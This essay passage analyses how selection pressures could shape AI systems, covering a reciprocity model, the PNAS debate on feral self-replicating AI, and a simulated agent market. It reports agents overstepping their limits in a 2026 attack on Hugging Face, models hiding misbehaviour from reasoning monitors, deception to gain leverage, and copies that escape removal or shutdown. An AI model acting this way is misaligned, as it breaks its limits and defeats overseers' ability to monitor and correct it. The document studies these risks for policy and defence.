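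*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, draft dated November 2026) models reciprocity mathematically. In the model, lineages of AI systems compete, and each lineage consists of many copies that share weights and infrastructure. In every generation, a copy either uses a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call "aligned" behaviour, or uses all of them to make more copies. The share of copies that provide the service is heritable, so selection can change it.

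In each generation there is a probability $p$ of a shock that hits a whole lineage at once, such as a failure in its shared software. Humans then restore a copy with probability $s$ if it was aligned and $1-s$ if it wasn't, so $s$ measures how well people tell the two apart. A lineage may also be able to restore some of its own copies. If humans give no rewards at other times, selection favours an aligned share of

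$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\left[(1-s) + \frac{h_A}{h_H}\right]$$

or zero if the result is negative, and at most one. Here $h_A$ is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and $h_H$ is the capacity of humans to restore it.

In this model, helping people insures a lineage against shocks. A lineage that never helps grows faster in normal times but may lose nearly everything in a shock. Suppose shocks occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. If people always judge correctly and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of copies help. If people judge correctly 95% of the time, the share drops to 15%, and below about 86% accuracy it is zero. Even with perfect judgement, the share is zero once the lineage's ability to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's ability to restore it.

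If people can't tell the two kinds of behaviour apart at all, selection never favours helping. This holds even if helpful AI makes humanity richer and better able to maintain AI systems, because lineages that contributed nothing benefit equally. The careful company in the earlier table had the same problem, since its caution also benefited its rival.

### When helping stops paying

Selection can undermine the arrangement by acting on either the AIs or the people. AI lineages may put effort into restoring themselves, or become so numerous that a fixed amount of human help, divided among them, is too small to matter. Judging AI behaviour takes effort, and people who don't bother may get the same benefits as those who do. If everyone benefits equally, the people who judge carefully leave fewer descendants in the model and eventually disappear.

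Aligning only some AI may also not be enough. Suppose that an aligned copy does people as much good as an unaligned copy does harm, and that AI's influence grows without limit as it becomes more common. Humans then need more than half of all AI activity to be aligned. If only 10 or 20% is aligned, and AI systems can multiply fast enough without human help, the human population eventually disappears.

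Chance can decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different shocks, alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations in 52% of runs. In the model, humans can't die out if AI depends on them completely for restoration, because the AI population then collapses as the human population shrinks.

In Lo and Zhao's model, people can also restrict systems that they judge to be unaligned. Moderate penalties favour real compliance, but very strong ones can favour systems that merely look compliant or that evade the restrictions. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Alignment produced by restrictions gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless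 people continue to reward it.

The model includes Cowen's first ingredient but not really his second, since its AI systems don't respond to contracts. It is also unrealistic in having careful judgement spread or disappear among people by heredity, over generations of 25 to 30 years. Real people can change their minds, pass a law or pay inspectors out of taxes.

More importantly, nearly all the gloomy results assume that people help AI systems only after a failure. In today's market, customers pay for useful systems all the time, and the money pays for more copies. Lo and Zhao allow for this with a reward $B$, measured as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. Selection favours complete alignment if

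$$(2s-1)B \geq c$$

If helping puts a system at a 10% disadvantage and people correctly judge whether it helped 95% of the time, a reward of about 11% is enough to offset the disadvantage. If they are right only 60% of the time, the reward has to be 50%. Flattery makes the disadvantage harder to offset, because a system that flatters its judges can get the reward without helping.

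## Control over copying and its loss

As long as someone decides which copies of an AI system run, customers can reward it for being helpful and regulators can fine the company that runs it. A system that spread without permission would escape both pressures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI development is heading towards an ecosystem in which systems spread this way. Boudry thinks they overstate how close it is, and they argued about it in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

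### What would end a breeder scenario

A breeder scenario turns into an ecosystem scenario when three things are true of the same population:

1. Copying without permission. Systems make new copies of themselves that no person has approved.
2. Inherited differences. The copies vary, and each tends to resemble the one it came from.
3. Differences that affect persistence. Some of the variation changes how long a copy keeps running or how many further copies it leaves.

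A program that makes only exact copies of itself without permission can fill a network, but it can't adapt, so a fix that stops one copy stops them all. Farmed chickens inherit differences that affect their persistence, but they don't reproduce without permission.

People can give up control of reproduction while keeping control of selection, or the reverse. *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots into four types, according to whether people help with reproduction, selection, both or neither. Robots still need help to reproduce, because 3D printers can't make good motors or logic boards and a person has to install them. That person could end the robots' evolution by refusing to assemble any more. Software needs no assembly, but it needs a computer, so computer owners have a similar power if they know what their machines are running.

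In most evolutionary algorithms, a single main loop makes all the copies, so stopping the loop stops evolution. Eiben and colleagues contrast this with systems in which individuals control their own mating and no central program manages the population. To stop such a system, someone would have to find every individual.

### The argument in PNAS

Müller and colleagues list current work that they think is making AI evolvable, including evolutionary searches over prompts and models, agents that reward themselves and agents that deploy themselves. They draw their main evidence about ecosystem scenarios from biology and digital experiments such as Tierra.

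The three researchers think an AI system could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the behaviour of mammals. The centre adds that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take resources that people need to survive. The researchers therefore consider the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity by itself a more important threshold than human-level intelligence.

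Evolving AI might also not have to wait for useful mutations. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking in resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains the paper's suggestion that a language model could do something similar by working out which abilities it lacks and finding code that supplies them.

Szathmáry is known for his work with John Maynard Smith on major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms. The paper suggests that evolvable AI could be another major transition. In the announcement, he warns that AI might then replace people or at least dominate them. That warning goes well beyond the evidence from Tierra, whose parasites lived off other programs in a sealed memory.

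Boudry's PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, rests on the point that people still choose the tests and control the copying. In their reply of 2 July, Müller and colleagues describe how that control could be lost. An AI system could gain leverage over people by deceiving them, then use that leverage to gain further abilities, which could include copying itself with inherited differences. This could happen without any earlier evolution in the wild, so it is a fair answer to the point that all AI so far is domesticated. But each step is only a possibility, and Müller and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of them is.

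### Selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) shows how inherited differences and unequal persistence can affect a population without unauthorised copying. The experiment used populations of 20 agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

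Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token, or short piece of text, that it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt, and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the program replaced two agents at random in each round.

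| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per task, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

An agent that wrote 309 tokens in every round of the token market would go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 would last until the seventeenth. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" therefore spread, but they also made the agents bad at arithmetic, because the model does better when it writes out its working. This loss of accuracy is a correlated response like the ones in farm animals. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82.

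The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting alone may tend to make prompts longer and answers more accurate. If so, selection in the token market overcame that tendency. In eight of the ten token runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

None of the agents knew about the payments or received any feedback, so they could not have been scheming. This wasn't an ecosystem scenario either, because the researchers wrote the payment rules and their program made every copy. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. A researcher who disliked the silent calculators could have added a fine for wrong answers. If agents could instead spend their earnings on starting copies of themselves, and nobody could close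 their accounts, the same prompts might spread without anyone being able to change the rules.

### Why imperfect removal favours evasion

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that once a population copies itself without permission, attempts to remove it will select for copies that are hard to remove. Antibiotics have had this effect on bacteria. Penicillin easily cured most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections when it became available in the mid-1940s. According to the US National Academies, infectious bacteria have since evolved strong defences against all but the newest drugs.

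Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and one of them is unusually hard to find. Each copy makes ten new ones and then stops. In each generation, defenders remove 99% of the common type but only 80% of the rare type, so the common type shrinks to a tenth of its size ($10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$) while the rare type doubles ($10 \times 0.2 = 2$).

| Generation | Common type | Rare type | Total |
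|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 2 | 100,002 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 | 1,008 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| 6 | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

These are averages, and random variation gives the rare type about a 16% chance of dying out. If it survives, defenders who count only the total will see it fall for five generations and then recover fully. The share of copies they remove is a better warning, because it drops from 99% to 96% in the fifth generation, while the total is still falling.

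In a passage that Boudry quotes, the PNAS paper says that attempted control will select for the ability to get around it "unless 100% efficient". This is true of the mix of types, but a population can disappear even if control is imperfect. If each copy makes $k$ others and defenders remove a share $d$ of them, the type declines whenever

$$k(1-d) < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad d > 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

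When each program makes ten copies per generation, defenders have to remove more than 90% of every type to make it decline. If they removed 95% of the rare type instead of 80%, its numbers would halve each generation and it would soon be gone. The defenders' task is hard because they also have to exceed 90% for types that don't exist yet.

Harsh removal also gives new types fewer chances to arise. Suppose that no copy is hard to find at first, but a chance change makes one new copy in 100 million hard to find. If defenders remove 99% of copies, the million programs make about 11 million more before they die out, and there is a 10% chance that at least one is hard to find. If defenders remove only 91%, the programs make about 100 million more, and the chance rises to 63%. Strong measures favour an evasive type more once it exists, but weak measures are more likely to produce one because the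 programs make more copies before they die out. Müller and his co-authors' argument therefore supports acting early and thoroughly, and gives little reason to think that control is futile.

Biologists face a similar problem with genetically engineered microbes. *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* cites a US National Institutes of Health guideline of fewer than one escape per 100 million cells. A flask in Lenski's experiment ends the day with about 500 million cells, so at that rate it would contain about five escapees. The paper warns that existing systems may not be good enough as people use such organisms on a larger scale.

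Repeated escapes make control harder to keep. In 2006 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleagues concluded that trying to contain a flu pandemic at its source would probably only delay it, because a virus able to enter the human population once would probably do so several times (Harvard Gazette, *Containment buys time but…*, 2006). If health authorities have a 90% chance of containing each outbreak, they have a 35% chance of containing all of ten. A delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare.

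### Computer viruses and parasites

Boudry accepts much of this. He thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through deliberate release, and that eliminating them all would be very hard. But he doubts this would be a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up for decades with computer viruses, the closest thing to feral AI so far. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, but they update their protection long before it has infected every computer. A reader commenting on Boudry's site adds that viruses and worms have been spreading since the 1980s, on what are now billions of machines, without taking over the internet.

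This record is reassuring about defenders, but it is a weak test of the evolutionary argument, because viruses copy themselves without permission but largely lack useful inherited differences. Some alter their own code as a disguise, but new methods of attack have come mainly from programmers. An AI agent that could rewrite itself might produce useful changes that its copies inherit. On the other hand, a virus can be tiny, whereas a capable language model takes up many gigabytes and usually needs expensive chips, so it can run in fewer places and a computer's owner is more likely to notice it.

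Boudry also draws on biology, where parasites almost never kill off their host populations, viruses often become less lethal, and arms races rarely end with a permanent winner. He expects domesticated AI systems to help people hunt down feral ones. He mentions one exception, the large animals our ancestors hunted to extinction, but points out that those animals had no comparably intelligent defenders.

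Parasites seldom wipe out their hosts, partly because they need them. An AI system that depended on people for electricity, chips and repairs would be in the same position. A system that could maintain itself would be more like a competitor, and competitors can drive one another to extinction. The rabies example supports Boudry's view and the shared-resources argument supports that of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, so which view is right depends largely on how long AI will need people. Survival of the host population is also a low standard, since Europe's population survived the Black Death, which killed roughly a third of its people or more.

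Another of Boudry's readers objects to comparing feral AI with wolves, which have never been domesticated. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. Feral AI would likewise start with the dispositions its developers had selected. This is probably right at first, but some dispositions would last longer than others. A habit of polite conversation might not stop a copy from reproducing, but a habit of shutting down on request would disappear first, because the copies that obeyed would leave no more descendants.

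### Whether AI agents evolved in 2026

The most serious known case of unauthorised agent activity is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents broke into Hugging Face, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

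This was a breach of scope, meaning the agents acted outside their task and the limits they had been given. Evolution is a change in a population over generations, and an agent can breach its scope without leaving any copies, just as a hen can escape the yard without founding a feral flock. OpenAI lists acts of communication, intrusion and access, but none of reproduction.

In a letter to PNAS dated 10 July, Rana and Singh propose assessing whether an AI system and the software around it contain a working evolutionary loop. They list five properties, which can be applied to both this incident and the simulated market.

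| Property | Agents in the simulated market | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself or starting new instances | No, the researchers' program did this | Not among the actions OpenAI lists |
| Lasting prompts, memories or code that others inherit | Yes, prompts | Possibly, through shared messages |
| A source of variation | A language model rewrote the prompts | Possibly, through what agents told one another |
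| Selection pressure | Bankruptcy | Possibly, through OpenAI's training |
| Access to the outside world | Only a tool for submitting answers | Yes, including another company's systems |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an unauthorised message board that the agents used to coordinate their attack over several days. If some agents read and repeated what others had written, methods that worked could have spread. That would be a kind of inheritance, though more like word of mouth than genetic transmission. It would have ended when OpenAI shut the agents down, unless a record of the methods reached later agents.

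Selection more likely happened in OpenAI's own training. According to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and that the failure was one of alignment as much as security. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. If any did, people had written a score that favoured a disposition they didn't want. This would be a breeder scenario going wrong, as with Muir's commercial hens, and the remedy would be to change the training.

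Outsiders can't yet settle that question. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The behaviour emerged in May, so their investigation left out most of the period in which training could have encouraged it.

Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or without authorisation, though they say this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. The studies provide evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves without permission, but they don't show that copies have inherited useful differences or that any population has persisted outside human control.

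### Controlling and recording copies

The PNAS paper recommends absolute central control over reproduction. It also recommends treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

Open-weight models make absolute control over copying hard to achieve. A government could restrict new releases, but it couldn't recall the old ones. It would also have to decide who runs the central authority, and a mistake in that choice would affect everything. A more modest target would be for each unauthorised copy to produce fewer than one further copy on average. By the formula for removal, the population of copies would then die out. Several independent measures could help meet this target.

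The National Academies recommend confining genetically engineered organisms with several methods that have different strengths and weaknesses, because any single method can fail. If two independent barriers each let through one copy in 10,000, only one in 100 million gets past both. But the second barrier adds nothing if the same flaw defeats both. Two software checks built on the same language model might well share a flaw.

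Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, merged models, reward models and settings. If developers build three generations of variants from a model, with ten variants of each parent, and someone then finds a fault in the original, there are 1,110 descendants to check. A lineage record would list them. It would also help investigators trace a fault to its origin, as saved generations do in an evolutionary search. But the records won't include copies that spread without permission, so they are more useful for keeping a breeder scenario under control than for ending an ecosystem one.

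They also propose conditions that a system has to meet before release. The agent may not acquire cloud computing itself, unsupervised deployment is banned, variants must carry a digital signature that the developer can revoke, and shutdown must be tested under unfamiliar conditions. Revoking a signature stops a variant only on computers that check signatures, so cloud companies would have to take part.

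Rana and Singh's five properties need sharper definitions to work as a legal test. A coding agent that starts ten helpers for one job and closes them an hour later is already creating new instances. It may also keep a memory, rewrite its own tools, compete for customers and browse the web, so it could have all five properties without posing much risk. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but propose mostly yes-or-no rules. Regulators could instead measure how long copies last after their task ends, whether they can start others without approval, and what share of them stop when told to.

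Boudry and the three researchers agree on one remedy, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. A ban won't stop someone who wants to cause harm, and Boudry's own prediction implies that it will eventually fail, but it could still reduce the number of escapes. If defenders have a 90% chance of containing each escape, reducing the number of escapes from ten to two raises the chance of containing them all from 35% to 81%.

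### The precautionary principle

The broader dispute is about how much to restrict AI while experts disagree. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoke the Rio Declaration's precautionary principle but go further than its text. They argue that because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to address the risks "according to the worst possible outcomes" within the range of expert opinion. They also find it alarming that their intuition agrees with that of Hendrycks, who reached similar conclusions from within AI research.

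Boudry replies that the principle ignores the harm that precautions do. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and for delays to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He also mentions countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. He questions the experts too, arguing that many AI researchers are naive about psychology and biology, which he thinks are needed along with machine learning to predict what an AI system would want.

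Worst-case reasoning can also lead to contradictory advice. If people will need well-behaved AI systems to hunt down feral ones, as Boudry expects, a rule that slowed all AI development could leave them without that defense. Restricting AI might then have the same worst outcome as not restricting it.

Boudry leaves room for what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an anti-catastrophe principle, for risks that are terrible and irreversible. The Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures. So the two sides may disagree less about policy than about principles. Few useful products need to copy themselves without permission, so a ban on releasing agents that do would sacrifice little and could be worthwhile even if the danger is remote. Central control over every copy of every model would have much greater drawbacks, because it would end open-weight development and give one authority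 great power. To justify it, supporters would need better evidence about how likely an ecosystem scenario is.

The PNAS paper asks whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objects that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, and that no AI system has such a history. The reply answers that the comparison was about regulation, since all conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases were known before the pandemic and stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route. He thinks a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have been sensible, but would only have made a pandemic less likely. A ban on self-replicating agents could likewise only reduce the risk.
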